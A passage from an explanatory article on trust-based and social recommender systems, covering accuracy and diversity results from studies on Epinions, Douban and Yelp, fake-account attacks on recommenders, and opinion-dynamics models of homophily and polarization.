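| People the user trusts directly | 17.5% | 0.674 | 1.326 | 1.075 |
| People within two trust links | 30.6% | 0.820 | 1.571 | 1.258 |
| People within three trust links | 42.5% | 0.854 | 1.650 | 1.285 |
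| Everyone, equally | 96.6% | 0.872 | 1.727 | 1.300 |

Directly trusted reviewers gave the smallest errors in every column, and they helped people with unusual tastes as well as new users. But each row describes a different set of users and ratings, and Massa and Avesani did not compare the methods on ratings that every method could predict. A new user whose one trusted reviewer has rated the same camera may be easier to predict than a new user chosen at random. The 0.674 figure also leaves out the more than 80% of new users for whom direct trust produced no predictions.

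As the system follows longer chains of trust, its errors rise towards those of the plain average. At three links, its advantage for new users has nearly disappeared, and it predicts ratings of disputed products less accurately than collaborative filtering does. Raising the distance limit therefore moves recommendations away from the echo-chamber extreme and towards majority opinion.

Trust seems to add information that past ratings lack. The average member trusted about ten reviewers and had enough ratings in common with about 161 people for the system to calculate a similarity, but fewer than two people were in both groups. Global reputation was much less useful. Weighting reviewers by PageRank gave an error of 0.847 over all ratings, slightly worse than weighting everyone equally, and using only the 100 highest-ranked reviewers raised the error to 0.973. According to Massa and Avesani,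 the most trusted reviewers gave more varied ratings than other members, which made them poor guides to ordinary taste.

The advantage on disputed products was fragile. In *A Comparative Analysis of Trust-Enhanced Recommenders for Controversial Items*, Victor, Cornelis and colleagues (2009) pointed out that standard deviation can be a misleading measure of controversy. Suppose eight of ten people give a product 4 or 5 stars, one gives it 2 and one gives it 1, for a standard deviation of 1.34. A product with one 1, two 2s, three 3s, two 4s and one 5 has a lower standard deviation, 1.15, although its reviewers agree much less. Victor and colleagues therefore added a second measure, the share of ratings outside the most popular pair of neighbouring scores, which is 0.20 for the first product and 0.44 for the second. They also required at least 20 ratings, since two or three people can disagree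 by chance. Only 266 of the nearly 140,000 products in the same Epinions data met all the criteria.

On those 266 products, collaborative filtering had an error of 1.34 stars and predicted 81% of the ratings. MoleTrust's formula, using direct trust, had an error of 1.32 stars but predicted only 40%. Direct trust also produced more large errors. Its root mean squared error, which gives large errors more weight, was 1.65, against 1.58 for collaborative filtering. Following trust one link further raised coverage to 76% and lowered the root mean squared error to 1.56, about level with collaborative filtering. Victor and colleagues found no clear winner among the three established trust methods they compared.

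Massa and Avesani's wider gap may come partly from products with very few ratings, because their definition set no minimum number of ratings and would count a product with one 5 and one 1 as disputed. Still, trust predicted which side people took on disputed reviewers better than which side they took on disputed products. This isn't very surprising, because predicting whether Ana trusts Elif from the trust statements of people Ana trusts uses trust data to predict more trust data, while two people who trust the same reviewers can still disagree about a camera.

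### How much taste friends share

Trust links on a review site are probably a favourable case, since members create them to find useful reviews. The low overlap that Jiang and colleagues found between friends' choices averaged 0.10 on LastFM, 0.04 on Douban and 0.015 on Yelp. Low overlap partly reflects how little of a catalogue anyone samples. The average Yelp user in that data had chosen only about 12 of 14,284 businesses. Two people who each picked 12 at random would have an average overlap of about 0.0004, so friends on Yelp overlapped more than thirty times as much, though popular restaurants and living in the same town must account for some of the difference.

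Jiang and colleagues built networks of about 600 LastFM users that differed in how much friends had in common. Two social recommenders, DiffNet and MHCN, were more accurate when friends had more in common. The researchers then took the full networks, cut links between users whose choices suggested no similarity, and added the same number between users who seemed most alike. This improved all four recommenders they tried on all three datasets, by between 0.6% and 14% depending on the measure. An engineer who cares only about accuracy therefore has good reason to weaken links between people who are unlike each other.

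A person's own ratings are usually more useful to a recommender system than their links. In *A First Principles Approach to Trust-Based Recommendation Systems in Social Networks*, Stefanopoulos, Chatterjee and Zehmakan (2025) predicted each rating as a weighted average over everyone who had rated the item, and varied only the weights. On Epinions, weighting people by the share of trust contacts they had in common with the user gave an error of 1.05 stars. Weighting them by the share of rated items in common gave 1.02, and adding the two shares gave 1.00. These differences are small compared with the standard deviations, which were all around 0.25. The gap was much larger on two film sites. On FilmTrust, shared contacts gave an error of 1.14 and shared items gave 0.67. On CiaoDVD, the errors were 1.73 and 0.58.

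Some of that gap probably comes from the scoring. When a method had no basis for a prediction, the program returned a random number of stars, so low coverage raised the measured error. Random guessing on CiaoDVD gave an error of 1.82, not much worse than the error with trust weights, which suggests that many of the trust predictions were random guesses. Stefanopoulos and colleagues also kept only the most popular items and the people who had rated them. Rating histories work best for those users, whereas Massa and Avesani found trust most useful for people with hardly any history.

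The newest benchmarks show no consistent advantage for methods built around friends. In *PULSE*, Choi, Ham and colleagues (2026) compared six social recommenders with LightGCN, a graph network that uses only past choices. Three of the six, including RecDiff and Quan and colleagues' method for pruning links, ranked items less well than LightGCN on all three datasets (Douban, Yelp and Epinions). SGIL, which reweights links, beat LightGCN by 8% on Douban but by only about 1% on the other two. The best existing methods on Douban and Yelp used no social data, and a social method led only on Epinions, where ratings were sparsest. Choi and colleagues ran the three weakest social methods under different settings from those in the original papers, including a separate set of validation data for choosing when to stop training, so some of the drop in performance may come from stricter testing. *SoREX*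 (2025) also reports that the strongest rivals to its own system were LightGCN and a social variant of it, and that the success of methods designed for social data depended heavily on the dataset.

PULSE did use friends, and it beat the best of the 13 other methods by 8% to 9% on each dataset. It builds Ana's starting profile from her communities and friends, rather than learning a separate list of numbers for every user. It finds her communities in the friendship network and averages the numbers that represent them. It then combines this average with a summary of her friends' choices, giving more weight to friends who behave like her. Her own choices enter when LightGCN processes this profile.

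The benefit was clearest for newcomers. Choi and colleagues deleted the entire histories of 500 users and tried to predict what they had chosen. PULSE's NDCG for the top 20 items was 0.054 on Douban, against 0.027 for LightGCN, and 0.051 on Yelp, against 0.022. GBSR, another social method, nearly matched PULSE on Yelp but did no better than LightGCN on Douban, where people had about a third as many links. These results fit the original case for social data, that friends are most useful when the system knows little else. They also mean that newcomers' recommendations depend almost entirely on their social connections. Choi and colleagues did not measure how varied those recommendations were.

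### Fake accounts

Trust may also be harder to fake than a rating. If an attacker copies Ana's ratings into a new account, collaborative filtering will treat that account as her closest match and will probably recommend to her whatever else the account rates highly. Massa and Avesani argue that a trust-based system avoids this because neither Ana nor the people she trusts have declared trust in the fake account.

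Stefanopoulos and colleagues simulated a different attack on Epinions. They added 150 fake accounts, about 5% of the users in their test, which gave every item 1 star and exchanged trust links with one of the most trusted members. The error rose by 12% when the system weighted people by shared trust contacts, by 22% when it used shared items, and by 25% when it used both. The combined method went from the most accurate of the three to the least accurate, with an error of 1.25 compared with 1.17 for shared contacts alone. A method that followed random paths through the trust network had the smallest increase, 6%, but its error was higher to begin with.

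This was a demanding test for trust, since it assumed that a well-known reviewer would trust 150 bots. Even so, the spread of errors was again large compared with the differences between methods, and the researchers tried only one attack. A system that relies on trusted contacts keeps out fake accounts by ignoring strangers, but most strangers are real people, and some have tastes the user would never encounter among friends.

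### How varied the lists are

The results so far concern accuracy, but Sacharidis tested directly whether drawing on friends narrows what people are offered, using ratings of 23,185 films by 8,890 Douban users. The study compared plain matrix factorization with six versions that used social regularization, three with the average penalty and three with the pairwise penalty. Some versions treated all friends alike, while others gave more weight to friends whose past ratings agreed with the user's or whose position in the network was similar.

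Besides list diversity, Sacharidis measured group diversity and novelty. Group diversity is the average dissimilarity among all the films recommended to anyone in a group of friends. Novelty is the average dissimilarity between the films recommended to a person and those the person had already rated. The rating error in the table is the root mean squared error.

| Penalty | Friends weighted by | Rating error | List diversity | Group diversity | Novelty |
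|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.952 | 0.370 | 0.380 | 0.403 |
| Average | Nothing | 0.867 | 0.412 | 0.404 | 0.425 |
| Average | Agreement in ratings | 0.868 | 0.415 | 0.407 | 0.425 |
| Average | Network position | 0.835 | 0.410 | 0.403 | 0.422 |
| Pairwise | Nothing | 0.890 | 0.317 | 0.288 | 0.387 |
| Pairwise | Agreement in ratings | 0.884 | 0.358 | 0.328 | 0.402 |
| Pairwise | Network position | 0.934 | 0.297 | 0.286 | 0.381 |

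Every social version predicted ratings better than plain factorization. The average penalty also raised list diversity from 0.370 to about 0.41, while the unweighted pairwise penalty cut it to 0.317. The pairwise penalty reduced diversity more for groups (24%) than for individual lists (14%). So, at least for films, a system can use friends' tastes without making lists less varied, but this depends on the details of the method.

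Part of the difference may come from the pairwise penalty's stronger pull, because Sacharidis chose settings that suited plain factorization and used them for all seven models. The two penalties are identical for a user with one friend, and the average Douban user in this data had fewer than two, so any difference must come from better-connected users. Sacharidis measured diversity only in 48 groups, each made up of a person with more than ten friends and those friends, for a total of 1,394 users. The two penalties differ most in these groups.

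The weighted versions offer a partial check on this explanation. Weighting friends by agreement in ratings should usually weaken the pairwise pull, and list diversity recovers to 0.358, as expected. But weights based on network position are also below 1 for any two different people, and they produced the least varied lists, at 0.297. If a weaker pull always meant more variety, their diversity should have been between 0.317 and 0.370. The strength of the pull probably explains part of the split, but not in any simple way. Testing each penalty at several strengths would help settle this, but Sacharidis reports only one.

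There are other reasons to be careful with these numbers. The paper does not specify how it measured the dissimilarity of two films. If the measure came from each model's own representation of the films, the seven models' scores would not be strictly comparable. The dataset is a subset of a larger one that is no longer public. It contains 1,048,575 ratings, exactly the number of rows that fit below the header of an Excel sheet, so a spreadsheet may have cut the file short. Variety in films is also weak evidence about variety in political views.

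A broader comparison, which used a different measure of variety, found that social data usually reduced it. In *Leave No One Behind*, Li and Zhou (2025) tested five social recommenders with and without their social part on Yelp, Ciao (a product-review site) and Flickr (a photo-sharing site). In all 15 comparisons, the versions with social data found more of the items people had chosen. Catalogue coverage, the share of all items that appear in the recommendations, fell in 12 of them. For example, the top-100 lists from one system, DiffNet, covered 40% of the Yelp catalogue without social data and 17% with it. The exceptions were two other systems, MHCN on Ciao and Flickr and DESIGN on Flickr. MHCN's coverage on Flickr rose from 23% to 40%.

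Li and Zhou link the losses to the way these systems represent friends. As they trained DiffNet on Yelp, the numbers representing users and their friends became more alike, accuracy improved and catalogue coverage shrank. Late in training, the similarity declined and coverage began to recover. Their remedy, DivSR, first trains the recommender without social data. It then trains a social version, keeping each user about as similar to the average of their friends as in the first version. They report that this restores much of the variety with little loss of accuracy.

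One of the five systems, SocialMF, uses the average penalty that made lists more varied in Sacharidis's study. In Li and Zhou's tests, SocialMF reduced catalogue coverage by about a third on every dataset. The two findings are compatible. If everyone received the same 100 films, drawn from every genre and decade, each list would be very diverse, but most of the catalogue would never be recommended.

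Low catalogue coverage could mean that everyone sees the same popular items, which would make friend groups more alike, or that each group sees its own small selection, as critics of social recommenders fear. Comparing the recommendation lists of different friend groups would show which is happening, but neither Sacharidis nor Li and Zhou report such a comparison.

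## What the mathematics of averaging neighbours shows

A mathematical model can show whether averaging over neighbours makes groups more alike or more distinct, but only if people behave as the model assumes. Most of the models below describe people averaging one another's opinions, but much of the arithmetic also applies to software that averages its estimates of people's tastes.

### Repeated averaging

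The usual starting point is a model that the statistician Morris DeGroot published in 1974. At each step, everybody replaces their opinion with a weighted average of that opinion and their friends' opinions:

$$x_i(t+1) = \frac{w_{ii}\,x_i(t) + \sum_j w_{ij}\,x_j(t)}{w_{ii} + \sum_j w_{ij}}$$

Here $x_i(t)$ is person $i$'s opinion at step $t$, on a scale from 0 to 1, $w_{ij}$ is the strength of the link between $i$ and $j$, and $w_{ii}$ is the weight that $i$ gives to their own opinion. If a chain of friendships connects everyone and people give their own opinions some weight, the whole population eventually agrees. Golub and Jackson note in *How Homophily Affects Learning and Diffusion in Networks* (2008) that when all links count equally, each person influences the final opinion in proportion to how many links they have.

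Dandekar and colleagues proved that disagreement across links never rises at any step of this process, however homophilous the network is. The reason is easiest to see when one person updates at a time. The weighted average of a set of opinions is the point with the smallest weighted sum of squared distances to them, so anyone who moves towards their friends' average reduces their total disagreement with those friends. When everyone moves at once, people can overshoot, but total disagreement still cannot rise. For example, two friends with opinions 0 and 1 who ignore their own views will swap opinions, and their disagreement will stay at 1.

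It assumes that influence is equally strong in both directions, which is often untrue of a trust network. Suppose a reviewer and her ten followers all have an opinion of 0, and she trusts one person, whose opinion is 1. At each step, everyone moves to the average of their own opinion and those of the people they trust. After one step the reviewer has moved to 0.5, but her followers are still at 0 because they averaged in her old opinion. Disagreement across links has risen from 1 to 2.75. The rise is temporary, because the followers catch up in later steps.

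Disagreement across links can also be low in a society split into two factions, so Dandekar and colleagues offer the sum of squared differences over all pairs of people as an alternative. That sum can rise under DeGroot's model. For example, suppose a woman with an opinion of 1 has ten friends who know only her, and ten strangers have no link to any of them. The friends and strangers all start at 0. If everyone gives their own opinion the same weight as each friend's, a single step moves the ten friends to 0.5 and the woman to 0.09. Disagreement across links falls from 10 to 1.7, but the sum over all pairs rises from 20 to 26.8 because the friends have moved away from the strangers.

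Flocking is a variant of neighbour averaging in which, at each step, everyone in some set of people moves their opinion the same fraction of the way towards the set's average. Everyone in the set has equal influence, so no popular individual can pull a crowd away from the rest. Dandekar and colleagues proved that under flocking, the sum of squared differences in opinion over all pairs of people never rises.

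This theorem covers the overall spread of opinions but not group separation. In the earlier example, six people in two camps each moved halfway towards their own camp's average. Each camp's move is a flocking step. Opinion spread fell by about 1%, consistent with the theorem, but group separation doubled.

### Two groups that move closer and become more distinct

The same thing can happen when people do listen to the other side. Suppose a large population consists of two equal groups, whose opinions on some scale average +1 and −1. Opinions within each group have a standard deviation of 1, so about one person in six is on the other group's side of zero. Everyone has 20 friends, 16 from their own group and 4 from the other. Now everyone adopts the unweighted average of their friends' opinions.

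In the positive group, the new average opinion is

$$0.8\times 1 + 0.2\times(-1) = 0.6$$

and in the negative group it is −0.6. Individual differences also shrink, because the deviations of 20 friends partly cancel. The standard deviation within each group falls from 1 to $1/\sqrt{20}$, or about 0.22.

Opinion spread, the squared distance of each group's average from zero plus the variance inside the groups, falls from $1+1=2$ to $0.36+0.05=0.41$. But group separation, the gap between the averages divided by the standard deviation inside the groups, rises from 2 to $1.2/0.22$, or about 5.4. Fewer than one person in 250 is now on the other group's side of zero. People's opinions have become much more alike, but a person's group has become much easier to tell from their opinion.

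Further rounds continue both trends:

| Rounds of averaging | Group averages | Standard deviation within groups | Opinion spread | Average squared difference across a link | Group separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | ±1 | 1 | 2 | 2.8 | 2 |
| 1 | ±0.6 | 0.22 | 0.41 | 0.39 | 5.4 |
| 2 | ±0.36 | 0.070 | 0.13 | 0.11 | 10.3 |
| 3 | ±0.22 | 0.024 | 0.047 | 0.039 | 17.8 |

The gap between the groups shrinks to 60% of its previous size in each round. The differences inside the groups shrink faster, at least in these early rounds, so the ratio of the gap to those differences goes up.

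Whether averaging makes groups more distinct depends on how many friends people have and what share of them belong to their own group. If people have $k$ friends and a share $a$ of them come from their own group, the first round of averaging multiplies group separation by $(2a-1)\sqrt{k}$. With 20 friends, separation rises if more than about 61% are from the same group. At 60% it falls slightly, from 2 to 1.8, and at 50% the gap between the groups disappears in a single round. Some homophily is therefore necessary for averaging to make groups more distinct, but it need not be extreme.

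The calculation also assumes that people's deviations from their group's average are independent. But friends usually have more in common than their side of one question. They may go to the same church or read the same newspaper, and their deviations would then cancel less. If the deviations of any two of a person's friends had a correlation of 0.33, the standard deviation after one round would be about 0.6 instead of 0.22. It would shrink in the same proportion as the gap, so group separation would stay at about 2. Letting the number of friends from one's own group vary matters less. If each friend had an 80% chance of coming from one's own group, so that some people had 13 such friends and others 19, separation would still rise to about 4.2.

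The later rows of the table also assume that two friends rarely have other friends in common. Even then, 5% of what a person hears in the second round is their own original opinion, returning through their friends. In a close-knit circle, much more of what a person hears would be repetition, and the differences inside the groups would shrink more slowly.

### Mixing and denoising

Many recommenders use the same arithmetic. *Resolving Oversmoothing with Opinion Dissensus* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) shows that the averaging in several kinds of graph neural network is equivalent to opinion models like DeGroot's, and that over-smoothing corresponds to consensus. If the numbers in the table are a system's estimates of people's tastes, a few layers of averaging will bring the estimates for two groups closer together but also make them more sharply divided.

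Wu, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *A Non-Asymptotic Analysis of Oversmoothing in Graph Neural Networks*, analysed this case in detail. They call the shrinking gap between groups mixing and the shrinking variation within each group denoising. In their random networks, two members of the same group have a link with probability $p$ and two members of different groups with probability $q$. Each round multiplies the gap by

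$$\frac{p-q}{p+q}$$

which is 0.6 when 80% of links are within groups. Wu and colleagues describe mixing as undesirable and denoising as desirable, because they are studying software whose job is to work out which group each person belongs to. Someone worried about polarization would probably reverse the labels.

Averaging reduces noise only while each round brings in information from new people. After a few rounds, everyone's information has reached everyone else, and further rounds continue the mixing without adding anything new. Wu and colleagues estimate that the useful number of rounds grows no faster than $\log N/\log(\log N)$ for a network of $N$ people. For a million people this expression is below ten, which helps explain why graph neural networks work best with few layers.

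Their measure of noise eventually stops falling, at a variance of $1/N$ times the original, but group separation need not fall after that. The remaining noise is an error that everyone shares, so it moves both groups in the same direction. It can cause mistakes in software that classifies people by whether they are above or below zero, but it does not make the two groups harder to tell apart. In the example above, where everyone has exactly 16 friends on their own side, group separation keeps rising even as all opinions converge on one value. In a real network, separation would eventually level off, because people with more friends in the other group would remain between the two groups.

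Golub and Jackson found a similar pattern in a model of opinions, in which each group soon settles on its own view and then disagrees with the others for a long time. How long they disagree depends on homophily and hardly at all on how many friends people have, once they have enough to connect the network. Someone with nine friends in their own group and one outside it gets a tenth of their influence from outside, and so does someone with eighteen and two. In the two-group example, the gap between the groups takes about 1.4 rounds to halve when 80% of friends are from one's own group, 3 rounds at 90% and 34 rounds at 99%.

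Golub and Jackson compared their predictions with simulated averaging on more than eighty real friendship networks from American high schools and found a good fit. They also point out that software for finding similar people would increase the number of links, so news that people pass on to everyone they know would spread faster. But if the software also raised the share of links within groups, opinions that people form by averaging would take longer to converge.

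Repeated averaging can also line up people's opinions on separate issues. In the two-group example, individual differences on any issue average out sooner than the difference between the groups. After enough rounds, a person's view on taxes will predict their view on immigration, even if the two were only weakly related within each group at the start. DeMarzo, Vayanos and Zwiebel (2003), in *Persuasion bias, social influence, and uni-dimensional opinions*, assumed that people fail to notice when they are hearing the same information repeatedly, and derived that opinions on many issues then converge to a single left-right spectrum.

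### When people favour evidence for their own side

In all the results so far, groups move closer together in absolute terms. To get a model in which they move apart, Dandekar and colleagues added biased assimilation. They treat an opinion $x_i$ between 0 and 1 as the degree to which person $i$ supports one side of a question, and $1-x_i$ as the degree to which they support the other. The update becomes

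$$x_i(t+1) = \frac{w_{ii}x_i + x_i^{\,b}\,s_i}{w_{ii} + x_i^{\,b}\,s_i + (1-x_i)^{b}\,(d_i - s_i)}$$

where all opinions on the right are those at step $t$. The total strength of the person's links is $d_i$, and $s_i$ is the sum of their friends' opinions weighted by the strength of each link, so $s_i$ measures friends' support for one side and $d_i-s_i$ their support for the other. The person multiplies each by their own support for that side, raised to the power $b$. When the bias $b$ is 0, both multipliers equal 1 and the formula reduces to DeGroot's.

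Suppose someone has an opinion of 0.7 but gives it no separate weight, and their friends are evenly balanced between the two sides. With no bias, this person moves to 0.5. With a bias of 1, they stay at 0.7, because their preference for their own side exactly offsets the moderating effect of their friends' opinions. With a bias of 2, they move to 0.84. Dandekar and colleagues designed the formula to reproduce this shift towards a more extreme opinion, which Lord, Ross and Lepper reported in 1979 after showing mixed evidence to people who already had strong views on a question.

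They then applied it to two equal groups, one starting at some opinion above 0.5 and the other equally far below it. Let $h$ be the number of friends people have in their own group for each friend in the other. There are three possible outcomes:

| Bias | Outcome for any $h$ above 1 | With $h=4$ |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Everyone converges on 0.5 | $b$ below 0.4 |
| Moderate | The groups settle at two different opinions | $b$ between 0.4 and 1 |
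| High | One group goes to 1 and the other to 0 | $b$ of 1 or more |

Lasting disagreement replaces consensus when bias reaches $2/(h+1)$. If 80% of friends are from one's own group, as in the earlier example, $h$ is 4 and the boundary is 0.4. If 90% are, $h$ is 9 and a bias of 0.2 is enough to prevent consensus. The boundary for full polarization is 1 regardless of homophily.

Groups that keep disagreeing may have moved closer together or further apart, depending on where they began. With $h=4$ and a bias of 0.5, they always settle at about 0.87 and 0.13. Groups that start at 0.6 and 0.4 move apart to reach those positions, while groups that start at 0.95 and 0.05 move closer.

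Dandekar and colleagues conclude that homophily cannot polarize a society without biased assimilation. This conclusion follows from how they measure polarization. If it is measured by group separation, homophily made the unbiased averaging in the earlier example polarizing. They could not have seen this in their two-group model, because all members of a group start with the same opinion, so there is no variation within groups to shrink.

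Groups can also move apart without biased assimilation. Della Lena, Merlino and Zenou (2026), in *Affective Polarization, Media Outlets, and Opinion Dynamics*, model people who conform to their own group and reject the views of the other, and they identify conditions under which this leads to polarization or lasting disagreement. In a model like this, showing people more of what the other side thinks could push them further away. Choosing between such models requires evidence about how people actually respond to opposing views, which mathematics cannot provide.

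### Turning an average into a recommendation

Besides averaging, a recommender has to choose which items to show, and that choice can polarize people even if they have no bias. Dandekar and colleagues showed this with three simple recommenders that suggest books. Half the books are red and half are blue, which might stand for two political viewpoints. The software uses only data on who owns which books, not the books' colours, so people who own the same book take the place of friends.

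The basic operation is a random walk of three steps. It goes from the user to one of the user's books, then to another owner of that book, then to one of that owner's books. If the fraction of red books that people own varies from person to person with variance $V$ around an average of one half, a walk from someone whose collection has a fraction $x$ of red books ends at a red book with probability

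$$p = x\left(\tfrac12 + 2V\right) + (1-x)\left(\tfrac12 - 2V\right)$$

Suppose tastes are spread evenly from all blue to all red, which makes $V$ equal to 1/12. A typical owner of any given red book then has a collection that is two-thirds red, since people with many red books are more likely to own that one. For a user whose own books are 70% red, the probability is

$$0.7\times\tfrac23 + 0.3\times\tfrac13 \approx 0.57$$

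A recommender that simply suggests the book at the end of one walk will therefore suggest red books 57% of the time. An unbiased user, who is equally likely to accept either colour, ends up with new books that are less red than their existing collection. A biased user accepts a red book with probability 0.7 and a blue one with probability 0.3. The share of red among accepted books is then

$$\frac{0.57\times 0.7}{0.57\times 0.7 + 0.43\times 0.3} \approx 0.75$$

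which is more than the 70% the user already has. Dandekar and colleagues call a recommender polarizing when this happens. The recommendations were more balanced than the user's own collection, and the user's choices among them made the collection more one-sided.

Another of the three recommenders runs a very large number of walks and suggests the book where they end most often. In the model, a walk is slightly more likely to end at any given red book than at any given blue one, so with enough walks the suggested book is always red. The remaining recommender picks one of the user's books at random and suggests the book most similar to it by shared ownership. The two books always have the same colour, so the suggestions match the user's current mix of red and blue.

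| Method | Red among recommended books | Red among books an unbiased user accepts | Red among books a biased user accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of one random walk (SimpleSALSA) | 57% | 57% | 75% |
| Closest match to a random book the user owns (SimpleICF) | 70% | 70% | 84% |
| Most common end of many walks (SimplePPR) | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Recommending the single best-supported item turns a small lean in someone's books into entirely one-sided recommendations. Someone whose books were 51% red would get only red recommendations, although their walks would end at red books just 50.3% of the time.

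A system that averages friends' ratings and shows the items with the highest scores can leave out everything a minority of those friends like, even though the average includes their ratings. If 11 of Ana's 20 friends like every red film and the other 9 like every blue film, red films score 0.55 and blue films 0.45, so a list of the top ten contains only red films.

This is an extreme case because the model makes all books of one colour equally attractive. In a real catalogue, some blue books would be more popular than most red ones, and a list would usually contain both colours. The proofs also assume an unlimited catalogue and cover only the next book a user accepts, not how accepted books change later recommendations.

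### People who keep part of their first opinion

DeGroot's model predicts that any connected society will eventually agree about everything, which is plainly wrong. Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen's model, from 1990, allows for permanent disagreement by giving each person an initial opinion $s_i$ that never changes. The opinion they express, $z_i$, is an average of that initial opinion and the opinions their friends express:

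$$z_i = \frac{1}{1+d_i}\Bigl(s_i + \sum_j w_{ij}\,z_j\Bigr)$$

As before, $d_i$ is the total strength of the person's links. People repeat this step until their expressed opinions stop changing. Bhalla, Lechowicz and Musco (2023) show in *Local Edge Dynamics and Opinion Polarization* that the spread of expressed opinions still never exceeds that of initial opinions, whatever the network. In this model, a platform can at worst prevent people from moderating one another.

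Consider two groups whose members all start at exactly +1 or −1, with $a$ friends in their own group and $c$ in the other. In the positive group everyone expresses the same opinion $z$, and in the negative group everyone expresses $-z$, so

$$z = \frac{1 + az - cz}{1 + a + c}, \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad z = \frac{1}{1+2c}$$

The number of friends people have in their own group does not affect the opinions they express. With four friends in the other group, people express opinions of only 0.11 and −0.11. If each person loses one of those four friends, opinion spread rises by 65%, and if each loses three, it rises ninefold. Chitra and Musco (2019), in *Understanding Filter Bubbles and Polarization in Social Networks*, proved that random networks with two groups behave in much the same way. They call the result a "fragile consensus" because people seem to agree, but removing a few links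 between the groups would make their opinions diverge.

This differs from Golub and Jackson's finding that the share of friends in the other group matters and the number does not. The difference comes from the weight people give their initial opinion. In the formula above, the initial opinion counts as much as one friend of average strength, so a person with 20 friends gives it a weight of 1/21 and a person with 200 friends gives it almost none. If everyone gave their initial opinion a fixed weight of one half, the number of friends would no longer affect the gap. With 80% of friends in their own group, people would express opinions of 0.71 and −0.71, and the consensus would be neither close nor fragile.

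Keeping an initial opinion also limits how distinct groups can become. In the earlier example, individual opinions vary around +1 and −1 with a standard deviation of 1, and people have 16 friends on their own side and 4 on the other. When the initial opinion counts as much as one friend, opinion spread falls from 2 to about 0.015 and group separation rises from 2 to about 4.3. With a weight of one half, spread falls to about 0.77 and separation rises only to about 2.8. Wu and colleagues found the same trade-off in graph neural networks. Repeatedly returning to the starting values, a common remedy for over-smoothing, preserves more of the gap between groups but also more of the variation within them.

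### Choosing the network

If the network determines how much people moderate one another, a platform could in principle choose a better network. Musco and colleagues assumed that people follow the Friedkin-Johnsen model and looked for the network that minimizes the sum of opinion spread and disagreement across links. They kept the total strength of all links fixed, so the answer could not simply be to connect everyone more strongly.

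They used two small datasets of political discussion, one of 548 Twitter users who posted about the 2013 assembly election in Delhi and one of 556 Reddit users who posted in a politics forum. Software had estimated people's opinions from the text of their posts. The best network reduced the sum from 200 to 30 on Twitter, and from 138 to 0.0022 on Reddit, a factor of about 60,000. The best networks spread their weight over more than 100,000 links, but networks with fewer links than the originals did almost as well.

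Musco and colleagues had expected the networks that minimized the sum of disagreement and opinion spread either to divide into two like-minded blocks, which should minimize disagreement alone, or to have most of their links between people on opposite sides, which should minimize opinion spread alone. The best networks looked closer to random. This fits the two-group calculation, in which the gap vanishes in one round when half of everyone's friends are on the other side. But a platform could hardly replace its users' friendships with random ones, so these figures are a theoretical limit that a recommender could not reach.

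Chitra and Musco studied a platform that tries to show users content they agree with. It adjusts the strength of links to minimize disagreement, much as a feed might show more posts from some friends and fewer from others. Users settle on their expressed opinions, the platform reweights the links, and these two steps repeat until little changes. The platform must keep each user's total amount of interaction the same, and a parameter $\varepsilon$ limits how far the link strengths, taken together, can move from their original values.

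An identity in the Friedkin-Johnsen model suggests why this might backfire. Using sums of squares for all three quantities, and writing $P$ for the spread of expressed opinions, $D$ for disagreement across links and $I$ for the distance between what people express and their initial opinions,

$$P + 2D + I = \text{the spread of initial opinions}$$

The right-hand side stays the same whichever people are linked. In the earlier example of three people with initial opinions 0, 0 and 1, linking the dissenter to one of the others gives $0.222 + 2\times0.111 + 0.222 = 0.667$. Linking the two who agree instead gives $0.667 + 0 + 0$. A platform that eliminates disagreement has to increase one of the other two terms, and separating people who disagree tends to increase opinion spread because they no longer moderate each other's views.

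On the same Twitter and Reddit networks, with $\varepsilon$ at 0.5, opinion spread rose about 60-fold on Twitter and 700-fold on Reddit. On Reddit, disagreement across links, which the platform was trying to reduce, also rose for any $\varepsilon$ below 0.7, because users' opinions moved too far apart for the reweighting to offset.

These multiples are so large partly because the starting values were so small. On Chitra and Musco's scale from −1 to 1, the spread for 556 people cannot exceed 556. If it rose 700-fold, it must have started below 0.8, so a typical Reddit user was within about 0.04 of the average opinion. The model went from near-consensus to substantial disagreement, which is a smaller change than the 700-fold ratio suggests.

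The initial opinions are also uncertain. Nobody asked these users what they thought before talking to anyone. Chitra and Musco treated the opinions in people's posts as the model's final result and worked backwards, which gives

$$s_i = z_i + \sum_j w_{ij}(z_i - z_j)$$

and then cut off any value beyond −1 or 1. The average Reddit user in the data had about 32 links. If each link has a strength of 1, a user with a neutral expressed opinion who differs from each contact by only 0.05 comes out with an initial opinion of 1.6, which the cut-off reduces to the maximum of 1. Small differences in the wording of posts can therefore become extreme hidden opinions, which the platform then brings to the surface by weakening links. The experiment shows how strongly a Friedkin-Johnsen population could react to a biased feed, but it can't tell us whether these users had such opinions.

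Chitra and Musco also found a remedy with little downside for the platform. They added a penalty on the sum of the squared link strengths, which discourages the platform from concentrating a user's attention on a few contacts. With this penalty, opinion spread rose by at most 4% for any $\varepsilon$ they tried, and disagreement across links rose by at most 5%. In their model, most of the harm came from letting the platform put too much weight on a few links between people who agree.

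## Simulations in which recommendations, opinions and friendships change together

In Chitra and Musco's model, the platform and its users take turns, but on a real platform recommendations, opinions and friendships all change at the same time. For example, Ana might watch a documentary because her friends liked it, and the system then uses her choice when it recommends films to those friends. The documentary may change her view of its subject, and she may then unfollow someone whose posts now annoy her. Each change affects what the system recommends next.

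Such loops are usually too complicated to solve with equations, so researchers write rules of behaviour for a few hundred or a few thousand simulated people, run the simulation for many rounds and measure the outcome.

### A loop in which tastes stay fixed

In the simplest simulations, people's tastes and friendships never change, and only the record of their choices grows. *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2017) simulated 100 users and six recommenders. One recommender, social filtering, scores an item by which of a user's contacts have already chosen it and gives more weight to contacts the user trusts more. The researchers linked users with similar tastes, so the network had homophily from the start.

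In each round, every user picks one item based on its position in the list and a fairly accurate estimate of how much they will enjoy it. Users pick the tenth item over the first only if they expect to enjoy it more than six times as much.

Chaney and colleagues compared the overlap between simulated users' choices with the overlap under an ideal recommender that knows everyone's tastes. When they trained the recommendation systems only once, choices became slightly more similar than under the ideal recommender and then recovered. When they retrained the systems every round, on choices that earlier recommendations had influenced, the excess similarity kept growing for every system except one that recommended at random. Social filtering and matrix factorization made randomly paired users more alike by about the same amount. Recommending the most popular items had a larger effect, and matching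 items to users by their attributes had a smaller one.

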